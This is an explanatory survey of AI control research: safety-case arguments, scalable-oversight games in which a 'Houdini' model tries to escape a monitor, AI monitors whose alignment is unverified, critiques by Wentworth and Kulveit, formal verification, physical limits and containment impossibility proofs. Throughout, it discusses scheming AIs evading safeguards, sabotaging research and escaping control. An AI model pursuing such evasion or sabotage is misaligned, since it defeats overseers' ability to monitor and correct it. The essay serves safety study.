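A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Clymer and colleagues list control as one of four arguments that a developer could use in a safety case.

| Type | Claim | What could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting | Its abilities grow, or testers missed some |
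| Control | The AI couldn't cause a catastrophe under the existing safeguards | It can evade the safeguards, or somebody removes them |
| Trustworthiness | The AI could cause a catastrophe but reliably won't | It behaves differently in new conditions, or was pretending |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the AI to be safe | The advisers are wrong or dishonest |

A control argument is an inability argument with the safeguards added. For example, an AI might be able to help build a weapon with unrestricted internet access, but not while a monitor checks its actions. Of the four arguments, only trustworthiness rests directly on the AI's dispositions, although deference needs trustworthy advisers.

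Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down the table as AI becomes more powerful. Inability arguments stop working early, because an AI that could automate half of cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities the argument has to rule out. Control arguments work for longer, and developers could use them without fundamental research advances, which trustworthiness arguments for advanced systems will probably need. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also expected early cases to rest on inability, but was less confident about what comes next. It found no well-established methods for supporting control, trustworthiness or deference arguments, and noted that nobody had tried any of them under real-world stress.

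Researchers still use the scheme. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) endorses a shorter version (inability, control and alignment) and accepts the cautious practice of assuming that the AI is misaligned.

### Why its supporters expect it to run out

Redwood Research says this kind of control won't work for arbitrarily powerful AI. It distinguishes three thresholds. An AI is very dangerous if, without countermeasures, it could cause an existential catastrophe. It is transformatively useful if it could greatly reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research. It is uncontrollable if nobody could feasibly stop it from evading safeguards or sabotaging the tests of them. Redwood Research expects developers to reach the first two thresholds before the third. Control is meant for the period in between, when AI could help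 find a lasting solution, such as reliable alignment.

It also argues that developers would gain little by hurrying through the interval. Suppose safety researchers need 30 years to make all earlier efforts obsolete, and setting up the safeguards takes 3 months. An AI that speeds up research 30 times cuts the total to 1 year and 3 months. One that speeds it up 3,000 times cuts the research to a few days, but setting up the safeguards still takes 3 months. The hundredfold increase therefore saves only about a year, and the faster AI may be much harder to control.

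Carlsmith (2025), in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, says that an AI goes rogue when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. People can try to prevent this by changing its motives or its options. He thinks the main difficulty with restricting options is superhuman strategies, which people could neither anticipate nor detect in progress. He considers control of options most promising for systems short of superintelligence, and thinks superintelligence will probably also require a mature science of motivation. He also discusses rewarding an AI for cooperating. This might help, but it isn't worst-case control, because whether a reward works depends on what the AI wants.

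Two of Redwood Research's assumptions now look weaker. The first is that early useful AI probably wouldn't be vastly superhuman at hacking, persuasion or manipulating scientific results, the areas where such skill would defeat control. Casper and Mindermann report that new models have raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. Finding many flaws quickly is different from finding flaws that a human team couldn't understand in months, which is closer to what Redwood Research had in mind, but models are now nearer to that level. The second assumption is that the leading developers would have 1 to 3 years before others created large risks. That may have been optimistic if open-weight models trail the leaders by only 3 to 12 months.

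### When the overseer is weaker than the system

How long the interval lasts depends partly on how well people and weaker AIs can supervise stronger ones, a problem known as scalable oversight. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models play games against each other. One side, the Guard, tries to catch or stop the other, the Houdini. Each model gets an Elo rating for each role, on the scale that chess players use. A Guard rated E_G beats a Houdini rated E_H with probability

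p = 1/(1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50 percent. A Guard who is 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11.

The researchers then related skill at each game to general ability, which they measured with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In their model, skill is flat until an AI is able enough to play at all. It then rises in a straight line and levels off when extra ability no longer helps, as in noughts and crosses. A simple counting game showed all three phases.

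In the first of the four oversight games, Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a secret killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for a hidden fault in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping from a fictional company. More capable Guards did better in Debate and Wargames, while more capable Houdinis barely improved. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attacker more than the defender, mainly because more capable models more often produced a fault that worked at all, though their working faults were no better hidden.

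Engels and colleagues used these results to study chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every link has to hold. If general ability raises skill equally fast in both roles, their formula for n equal steps reduces to

P = [1/(1 + 10^((g/n − a)/400))]ⁿ

where g is the total gap in general ability and a is the Guard's advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability.

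| Gap g | Advantage a | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 200 | 15% | 18% | 14% | 5% |
| 1,500 | 900 | 3% | 49% | 83% | 88% |

Shorter steps make each link more reliable, but each additional link is another chance to fail. A long chain helps a lot in the second row because the game strongly favours a Guard of equal ability. In the first row, adding links soon hurts more than it helps.

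Engels and colleagues calculated the success rate for their own games at a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps. It was 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code, 9.4 percent for Wargames and 51.7 percent for Debate, where a judge guessing at random would score 50 percent. The rates fell further for stronger systems. By comparison, American safety standards call for fewer than one reactor core accident in 10,000 years of operation.

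These figures aren't estimates of how often real safeguards would fail. The researchers told the models to be deceptive, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. They calculated the chains from fitted lines and treated the links as independent, although real overseers might make the same mistakes. The games also tested only oversight, but a developer can also limit a system's access or give a sensitive task to a weaker model. Still, the pattern agrees with earlier work that *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites, in which weak models could judge strong ones in some conditions but failed when the gap became too large.

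Even a small failure rate adds up if the test is repeated. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which each failure would mean permanent loss of control. If p is the chance of failure in each round, the chance of still having control after k rounds is (1 − p)ᵏ. This chance drops below half after 7 rounds if p is 10 percent, and after 69 rounds if p is 1 percent.

### AI overseers of AI

A person can't read everything that a large group of AI agents produces, so most plans for worst-case control use AI monitors. The safety argument then depends on the monitors' intentions. Clymer and colleagues describe a case in which one model monitors another. Developers can assume that the monitored model is hostile, but they also assume that the monitor is reliable, and they need a separate trustworthiness argument to justify that.

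Redwood Research proposed using monitors that are too weak to scheme. It put GPT-4, a 2023 model, in this category, and wrote that it would be much more pessimistic if every model smarter than GPT-3 were secretly cooperating against people. This approach is sound but limited, because a monitor that weak may miss what a much stronger model is doing. A stronger monitor might catch more, but developers would then have to know whether it was secretly working against them.

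Casper and Mindermann say nobody has verified the alignment of overseer AIs, which they call a core research gap. They consider the gap more serious now that AI companies use AI throughout their research, including for safety evaluations. Those companies may find it harder to tell whether their oversight is working. A developer could have an overseer AI check every output and still be unable to justify trusting its judgments.

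### Whether scheming is the right problem

*The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025) argues that control research focuses on the wrong part of the risk. In Wentworth's simplified model, early transformative AI at roughly human level is followed by superintelligence. He thinks most of the danger comes from superintelligence, and that the main danger of early AI is that it will fail to work out how to align its successors.

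Wentworth thinks the typical path to disaster involves no scheming. A company asks its early AI how to align a superintelligence, and the AI produces "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer without building a superintelligence, so the company accepts it and goes ahead. Safeguards against deliberate subversion don't help, because the AI wasn't trying to subvert anything. Wentworth accepts that early AI might have a 2 to 20 percent chance of scheming successfully, but thinks this is a small part of the total risk.

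Buck Shlegeris, one of the main advocates of control, replied that Wentworth had described the limits of the approach fairly, but the argument did not convince him that control should get less than about 20 percent of safety research. He saw stopping an early AI from escaping or sabotaging research as a clear gain, and he considers getting useful research out of a scheming AI part of the problem that control should solve. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that they had traced their disagreement to how likely scheming in early AI would be, and how hard it would be to fix, compared with other problems, but had never debated that question.

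Another commenter gave an example in which the risk is 10 percent in the first stage and 99 percent in the second, so the chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.9 percent. Spending a billion dollars on control cuts the first risk to 5 percent and raises the chance of survival to 0.95 percent. Spending the same amount on alignment cuts the second risk to 98 percent and raises the chance of survival to 1.8 percent. The commenter concluded that both were worth funding, which is true on these numbers. But alignment raises the chance of survival 18 times as much, which supports Wentworth's view of priorities.

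The result depends heavily on the second risk. In the example, each investment doubles the odds of surviving one stage. If the second risk were 20 percent instead of 99, survival would start at 72 percent, and control would add about 4 points and alignment 8. If control were twice as easy to improve, as its supporters might well believe, the same money would double the odds twice and add about 6 points, still less than alignment.

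The example also treats the stages as independent, which is the weakest part of Wentworth's argument. A scheming AI that sabotaged alignment research would make the second stage more dangerous too, so control could reduce the risk in both stages. He seems right, however, that control can't turn bad research into good. Keeping an AI from doing harm and getting correct answers from it are different problems, and Shlegeris agrees that getting useful research from an AI that isn't scheming falls outside control.

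### Whether control makes people too bold

*AI Control May Increase Existential Risk* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that control could do harm. Kulveit expects that without control, society would usually stop a misaligned AI after an incident alarming enough to make people act. Control would prevent many of these moderate incidents but not the largest ones. He compares it to a dam that holds back ten-year floods but not fifty-year floods. People feel safe and build houses by the river, so the big flood does more damage than it would have done without the dam. The dam has an excellent record until a flood exceeds its limit, as did System A, which withstood shocks up to size 10 and then stopped for a month.

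A defender of control replied that most of what a scheming AI would want to do, such as sabotaging research inside a company, would never be visible from outside, so without control it would often succeed undetected and the public would get no warning. The defender also doubted that AIs would openly cause great damage until they had a realistic chance of winning, when a warning would come too late. Another commenter objected to leaving existing houses unprotected because of where other people might build later.

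A related worry is that control makes it easier to keep using a model that developers ought to withdraw. Developers who can get useful work out of untrustworthy AIs can use it to build superintelligence as easily as to improve safety. Casper and Mindermann similarly warn that scalable oversight could help developers build systems beyond what people can monitor, and they urge caution about "safetywashing", the use of safety to justify work that brings no net safety benefit. Shlegeris answered that the objection applies to almost anything that gives AI developers more options, and that control isn't a complete plan. Redwood Research would use control evaluations to decide when to stop, though the evaluations give no protection if a company ignores a bad result. Redwood also hopes that companies will delay building uncontrollable AI for as long as possible.

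Kulveit's reply about warnings is stronger. He points out that when defenders write that "we" would catch the AI, they mean the company, which would have strong reasons to announce only that its safety systems had worked as designed. Aviation became safer partly because crashes were public and forced governments to act. Casper and Mindermann recommend shared incident reporting for AI, modeled on the way aircraft makers pool accident data. This would answer much of Kulveit's objection if companies also had to report the attempts their safeguards stopped.

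## Control by mathematical proof and physical limits

Worst-case control depends on testers who can match the AI's best attack, and often on monitors whose intentions nobody has verified. A mathematical proof depends on neither. It covers every case its assumptions allow, including those no tester would think of, and holds however clever the attacker is. Some researchers therefore want to base control of powerful AI on proof. Others want to base it on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome.

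The best argument for proof is that checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) compares this to confirming that something is a needle rather than finding it in a haystack. A program that checks proofs can be a few hundred lines long, so people can inspect it thoroughly and don't have to trust or even understand whatever wrote the proof. If an AI tried to deceive its overseers with a proof of ten million lines, a sound checker would reject it over one false step. In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues ran, the Guard became less likely to win as the Houdini's rating rose relative to its own. A sound proof checker doesn't become less reliable against a stronger prover, because the prover's ability can't make a false step valid.

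Testing can reveal a failure but can rarely rule one out. Dalrymple and colleagues write that testers spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade once engineers had a better theory. Better materials presumably helped too. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argued that the law should ban artificial general intelligence that lacks quantitative safety bounds, just as it bans the sale of drugs without them.

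### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guaranteed safe AI" for approaches that combine three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes, or at least a bound on the probability that the AI violates the specification. The world model is necessary because harm depends on an output's effects. For example, whether a payment agent's order does harm depends on who gets the money.

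The guarantee then has this form: if the world model is adequate and the specification captures the harm,

P(harm) ≤ δ

where δ is the bound that the verifier has established. To remove the two conditions, one has to add the chance that each of them fails:

P(harm) ≤ δ + m + s

Here m is the probability that the world departs from the model, and s is the probability that harm occurs even though the AI has met the specification. Harm can occur only in one of these ways or through a violation that the model allows for, so the sum is an upper bound. A perfect proof reduces δ to zero but does not change m or s. If m and s are each 1 percent, the best available bound is 2 percent.

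Small errors in the model matter more the longer a system runs. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a system proved safe for n steps will in fact be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If a controller acts once a second and ε is one in a million, the guaranteed probability falls to 99 percent in less than three hours. To keep it at 99 percent for a year, ε would have to be about 1 in 3 billion. The real risk may be much lower, since a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm, but the proof can't guarantee that.

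The paper ranks possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide.

| Part | A weak version | A strong version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A learned simulator that nobody can inspect | A model that experts have audited in full, or one derived from physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of human judges | A formal definition that covers all the important harms |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proven bound on the probability of failure |

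Engineers already routinely write specifications for many physical controllers, such as those that keep a drone within a safe region. Specifications are much harder to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Developers could substitute something measurable, such as the number of complaints, but a capable AI might then find ways to reduce complaints without reducing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also require that an AI be able to satisfy the specification completely, so that it has nothing to gain from optimizing further.

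### A tank with one inflow

A controller that keeps a water tank from overflowing illustrates the three parts. The tank holds 1,000 litres. Once a minute the controller reads a level sensor, which is accurate to within 10 litres, and opens or closes an inlet valve for the next minute. An open valve lets in at most 50 litres a minute, and a closed valve lets in nothing. People draw water whenever they like. These facts make up the world model, and the specification is that the level never exceeds 1,000 litres.

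The controller opens the valve only when the reading is 940 or less. If the valve is open, the true level was at most 950 litres at the start of the minute, so it is at most 1,000 at the end. If the valve is closed, the level can't rise. So a tank that starts at or below 1,000 litres never exceeds that level. This proof covers every pattern of water use, which testing could not do.

Now suppose that the tank has no lid and heavy rain adds 2 litres a minute. If the level is 970 litres, the valve is closed and nobody is drawing water, the tank fills in 15 minutes and then overflows. The proof is still valid, and the controller did what the engineers had proved it would do, but their proof covered only a tank with one inflow, and the rain added a second.

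A more cautious model would have exposed the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate it. Suppose the engineers allow for up to 5 litres a minute from unknown sources. The proof then fails, and changing the 940-litre threshold can't fix it, because a controller that can only close the inlet can't remove water that enters from elsewhere. The engineers therefore learn, before they build anything, that the tank needs a drain. If the drain removes at least 5 litres a minute and opens whenever the inlet closes, a threshold of 935 works. With the inlet open, the level can rise from 945 litres to at most 945 + 50 + 5 = 1,000. With the inlet closed, the drain removes at least as much water as the unknown sources add.

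The new proof still assumes that unexpected inflow will not exceed 5 litres a minute, much as a control engineer's robustness margin assumes a maximum error in the model. The specification also covers only the level in the tank, so a drain that floods somebody's cellar would still satisfy it.

### Estimating harm when proof is out of reach

Nobody can write a model like the tank's for everything that a general-purpose AI agent might affect. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating the chance of harm instead. The paper describes a "Scientist AI" that would be non-agentic, meaning it would pursue no goals in the world. It would form theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities. One use would be as a guardrail for an AI agent. When the agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely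 the action is to cause various harms, and the guardrail would block it if the probability exceeded a limit that people have set.

The estimate takes in every theory that might explain the data, not just the most likely one. If D is the data and T is a theory, then

P(harm | action, D) = Σ P(harm | action, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum runs over all the theories. Suppose an agent wants to update the software on a hospital's computers. A theory with a probability of 90 percent implies that the update is harmless. Another, at 9 percent, implies a 1 percent chance of harm, and a third, at 1 percent, implies a 50 percent chance. The total is 0 + 0.0009 + 0.005 = 0.0059, or about 0.6 percent. A guardrail with a limit of 0.1 percent would block the update, and most of the reason for blocking it comes from the least likely theory.

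This proposal responds to Casper and Mindermann's point that nobody has verified the alignment of overseer AIs. A monitor without goals would have no motive to deceive anyone. To keep goals from emerging, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues would use a training objective that doesn't depend on the system's interactions with the real world. They would also ask it about a hypothetical world where it doesn't exist or has no influence, because otherwise it might learn to make self-fulfilling predictions, such as an election forecast that sways voters.

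They also expect a Scientist AI to become safer with more computing power. Its training objective has a single best solution, the correct probabilities, and more computation should bring the system closer to it. This would be a big advantage over present AI, but knowing that the system will eventually converge isn't enough to determine how large its error is today. Under the ranking in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a strong guarantee requires a bound on the error after a finite amount of computation, so a verifier that only converges in the long run is too weak.

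The estimate can also fail in the same way as the tank proof. If no theory in the set includes the rain, or if the one that does has far too little weight, the guardrail will allow an action it should block. Because small risks add up over many actions, people would also have to set the limit for a whole deployment and divide it among the actions.

### Proof becomes cheap

In 2024 the verifier looked like a serious obstacle, because proving even simple properties of ordinary software took rare expertise. For example, seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of code, has a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification for every input. Experts worked on it for years (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026, *The proof is in the spec*). In 2026 AI took over much of this labour, as Dalrymple and colleagues had thought it could.

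According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Claude worked from existing tests that feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It turned these tests into theorems that no input below a certain size could cause a crash, and a small trusted program checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that the work took a few weeks.

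*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how AI agents at Google DeepMind proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the processor behaves. A reviewer who read 100 lines an hour could read those in 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks. Reading the whole proof would take more than 30 years, but nobody needs to read it if the program that checks it is reliable.

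These results let developers verify much more of the software that confines an AI, such as the programs that enforce its permissions and store its logs, which would leave a misaligned AI fewer flaws to exploit. Developers can also require proofs from the AI itself. For example, a company could require a coding agent to prove that each change it submits preserves certain properties, and install only the changes whose proofs pass the checker. The company would then not have to rely on the agent's motives to preserve those properties.

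But these proofs cover ordinary software. They don't establish what a large AI model will do, and even perfect access controls don't stop an AI from misusing access it has legitimately been given.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Even for ordinary software, proofs guarantee less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic's proofs cover 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of a processor running Linux. EconoTimes notes that they don't show the libraries to be free of other bugs. The Signal proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging and not the whole library, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). Both projects published their assumptions. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) points out that even seL4 turned out to have bugs, and suggests that people stop calling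 software "formally verified" and instead specify which properties have been verified.

Tolmach and Klaus argue that proofs have become easy to produce, so the bottleneck is now the model and the specification. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a stake in this claim, but their examples are convincing. In one, researchers asked an AI to translate a deliberately false statement into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The AI specified that x was a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false statement became provable and a proof checker would correctly accept the proof.

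This kind of error seems to be common. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which the software accepted 89.5 percent of an AI agent's formal translations of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 percent had the same meaning as the original. In another study, AI models' formal descriptions of real programs scored nearly 100 percent on syntax but about 46 percent on agreement with the code.

An AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the theorem, and a scheming AI might have other reasons to do so. If one AI writes the model, the specification and the proof, its overseers are depending on its intentions again. People therefore need to write the model and the specification themselves, or at least read them closely. They also have to be able to state what they want as a formula, and nobody has one, in any language, for "the agent didn't mislead the client". *What TLA+ can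 and can't check* (Wayne, 2026) discusses limits on what can be stated in TLA+, a language in which engineers describe systems with many parts working at once. TLA+ can express the requirement that no two traffic lights are ever green together, but it can't express some other properties at all.

### Whether the world fits in a model

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues most directly against the idea of proving things about AI in the real world. Software follows exact rules, Dickson says, but physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with complete rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. Dickson says engineers have understood these limits for decades and finds it puzzling that advocates of proof have mostly dismissed them. Similarly, a speaker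 in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, said that specifications involving biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what all of human DNA does.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* anticipates much of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty, and it needs only as much detail as the specification requires. It can also represent people without predicting what they will do, by listing everything they might do and requiring the proof to hold in every case. The tank's model treats its users this way. But the method works less well when people can do more than turn a tap. If the model of an office allows for any email that any employee might send, very few useful agents will be provably safe in it.

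The paper's boldest reply is that if the world were too complex to model, an AI couldn't carry out an elaborate plan to seize power either, so any AI capable enough to be dangerous would show that a good enough model is possible. This doesn't follow, because the AI needs only one plan that works and can change it along the way, whereas a guarantee has to rule out every plan that could work. A stronger reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Somebody who read the tank's model could have asked about rain. The paper concedes part of Dickson's second point, however. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't settle whether a molecule is toxic to people, because that depends on facts about human cells that somebody has to observe.

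The case for formal verification is stronger when the task is narrower. Critics often cite the halting problem, which implies that no method can verify every possible program. In a comment on Dickson's article, one of Tegmark's collaborators replied that engineers don't need to verify every program because they can design systems to be verifiable. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a machine needs a list of forbidden sequences but no theory of disease, and its guarantee covers only what is on the list. Another commenter strongly supports writing code together with proofs about it, but still called the proposals that Dickson criticised "wildly unrealistic".

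Research funding has also moved towards engineered systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder where Dalrymple worked when the 2024 paper appeared, has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* page says the programme aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical computer systems and the machinery they run. Several of its theory projects have closed, and others are still developing languages for world models, specifications and proofs. New funding is open for cybersecurity. The programme still plans to verify AI systems against these specifications later. In the meantime, its work serves resilience as much as control, because a power station with verified software is harder to break into whether or not anyone controls the attacker.

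### Limits that no intelligence can pass

A different approach starts from what an AI can't do, however intelligent it becomes. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (Vermeer and Heitzenrater, 2025) summarises a report the pair wrote for the research institute RAND. They look for safeguards based on computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of manipulating the physical world. They hypothesise that even a superintelligence has to work within these limits, so engineers can treat it as an extremely capable attacker instead of an omnipotent one.

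They illustrate this with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. At first AIvan can find stored keys, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. As they assume AIvan is more and more capable, eventually even of inventing new physics, they add shielding against radio signals and encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Their last resort is a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message.

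No amount of intelligence is enough to break a correctly used one-time pad. Suppose Alice shifts each letter of a three-letter message along the alphabet by a separate random amount. There are 26³ = 17,576 equally likely keys, and for any given encrypted text, each possible message corresponds to exactly one of them. The text therefore fits YES exactly as well as NOT, so AIvan can't work out from it which one Alice sent. This is a theorem, but it assumes that the key is truly random, that nobody else has seen it and that Alice never reuses it.

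Most encryption relies on something weaker, the assumption that a problem takes too long to solve. Trying every 256-bit key is hopeless. If a conventional computer at room temperature erased one bit for each key, the minimum energy that physics allows would exceed what a trillion stars like the Sun emit in their lifetimes. But this calculation applies only to trying the keys one by one, and for most encryption in use, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

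People do sometimes find shortcuts. In July 2022 SIKE, an encryption scheme meant to resist quantum computers, reached the fourth round of the American government's process for choosing new standards. Later that month the mathematicians Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary processor. A safeguard that assumes a problem is hard fails if someone finds a fast way to solve it. Signal's protection against quantum computers also relies on a problem that nobody has proved to be hard, so no proof about its code can rule out a similar attack.

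The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticises the RAND report on practical grounds. It points out that the Stuxnet worm got into computers with no internet connection, and that an AI could manipulate people into defeating radio shielding or encryption. Neither example breaks a law of physics or mathematics. Stuxnet, for instance, could travel on memory sticks that people carried in. But Alice and Bob's security depends on people's habits as well as on theorems, and an attacker will target whichever is weaker.

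Vermeer and Heitzenrater acknowledge that an attacker can get around a secure system through people. They doubt that an AI could count on persuading someone, since each attempt risks exposure, and they suggest requiring several people to approve sensitive actions. This helps as long as an argument that persuades one person doesn't persuade the rest. They aim to make attacks take more time and resources and easier to detect, so that people have time to respond, and don't claim that any defence would be perfect. The critical essay replies that the report relies on AI improving slowly, because people would have to keep re-evaluating their defences, which could take years.

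## The case that control cannot be guaranteed

Vermeer and Heitzenrater hoped to use the limits of computation against a superintelligence. Those limits also apply to the people overseeing it, and some researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee lasting control of a sufficiently capable AI. They argue that no procedure can tell harmful programs from harmless ones in every case. An AI that keeps changing itself would have to pass such a check repeatedly, with no second chance if the check failed. They also expect people to be too slow to supervise such an AI, and competition to discourage companies from making it wait for human review. The claim about procedures is a theorem, but the case depends more on the other claims, which are mostly forecasts.

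### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. One that counts to ten halts, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number doesn't. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. A program of a few lines can search for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n greater than 2, such that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and stop when it finds some. It will never stop, because no such numbers exist. This is Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. Running the program couldn't have proved it, because however long the program ran without finding a solution, it might still have found one later.

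Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could write another program, G, that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P would halt when given its own text as input. If H outputs yes, G loops forever, and if H outputs no, G halts. When G is given its own text, it therefore loops forever if H's output is that G will halt, and halts if H's output is that it won't. H is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

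### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this result to AI. They describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives data D about the state of the world and acts on the world according to its output. The machine is containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. That strategy needs a function, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D would harm people.

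To show that no such function exists, they construct a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and input I, and does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I.
2. It runs HarmHumans, a routine that harms people and then finishes.

The first step is harmless because T has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T halts and the program reaches the second step. Anyone with a perfect Harm function could apply it to HaltHarm to learn whether T halts, for every T and I. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect Harm function. For instance, if T searched for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, a checker would in effect have to settle the theorem to correctly declare HaltHarm harmless.

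The proof is sound, and its conclusion follows from an older and more general result. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) stresses that the theorem is about a program's behaviour, not its text. Anyone can check, for example, whether a program's description has at most 100 states. But safety concerns what a system does, so the theorem applies to it.

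To get from programs in general to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues must also assume that the machine can simulate any program, that its input can include any program, and that it has at least one operation that harms people. A checker for the machine would then have to work for every possible program, because any program could be in the machine's input. They conclude that containment is incomputable.

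*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), an earlier version of the paper, called containment impossible in principle in its abstract. The 2021 abstract narrows this to "total containment", and the published paper adds that, at best, people would have to live with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". The press release, however, was titled *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, which the theorem doesn't establish.

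### What the theorem leaves open

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, published a reply soon afterwards, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). It points out that the theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, whereas developers need to check the program they want to run. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

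One of Alfonseca and colleagues' examples, the busy beaver, illustrates the difference. Among all simple machines with a given number of internal states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before it halts. No general method can identify busy beavers. When the paper appeared, researchers believed that about 40 remaining five-state machines would never halt, but they couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the remaining cases and confirmed that the leading candidate, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, is the five-state busy beaver. The general problem is still undecidable, but people have solved it for five states. They may not be able to solve it for more, since one six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it halts.

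Developers could therefore build programs that are easy to check. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but propose building AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned and requiring every AI to reach a final state in a finite number of steps. This works only for properties that still hold when operations are combined. Reading medical records and sending email may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both can send the records to a stranger.

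A checker could also reject everything it can't decide. If people run only programs it has proved harmless, they will never run a harmful one, provided that the definition of harm is right. They will also reject some harmless programs, as they would have rejected HaltHarm with the Fermat search in 1980. The unavoidable errors that Alfonseca and colleagues describe can therefore all be false alarms. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* uses Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that, in any consistent formal system strong enough to describe such an AI, some AIs are safe but can't be proved safe within the system. This too limits which safe AIs a checker can approve, but it doesn't force the checker to approve a dangerous one.

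Limiting a program's running time removes the halting problem. To find out whether a program halts within a million steps, one can run it for a million steps. In principle, halting is decidable for every real computer cut off from new input, because a machine with b bits of memory has only 2ᵇ possible states and must start repeating itself if it runs for more than 2ᵇ steps. In practice this doesn't help much, because even 300 bits give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A time limit also doesn't limit the consequences of a program's actions. An email that an AI sends in a millisecond can cause harm a year later.

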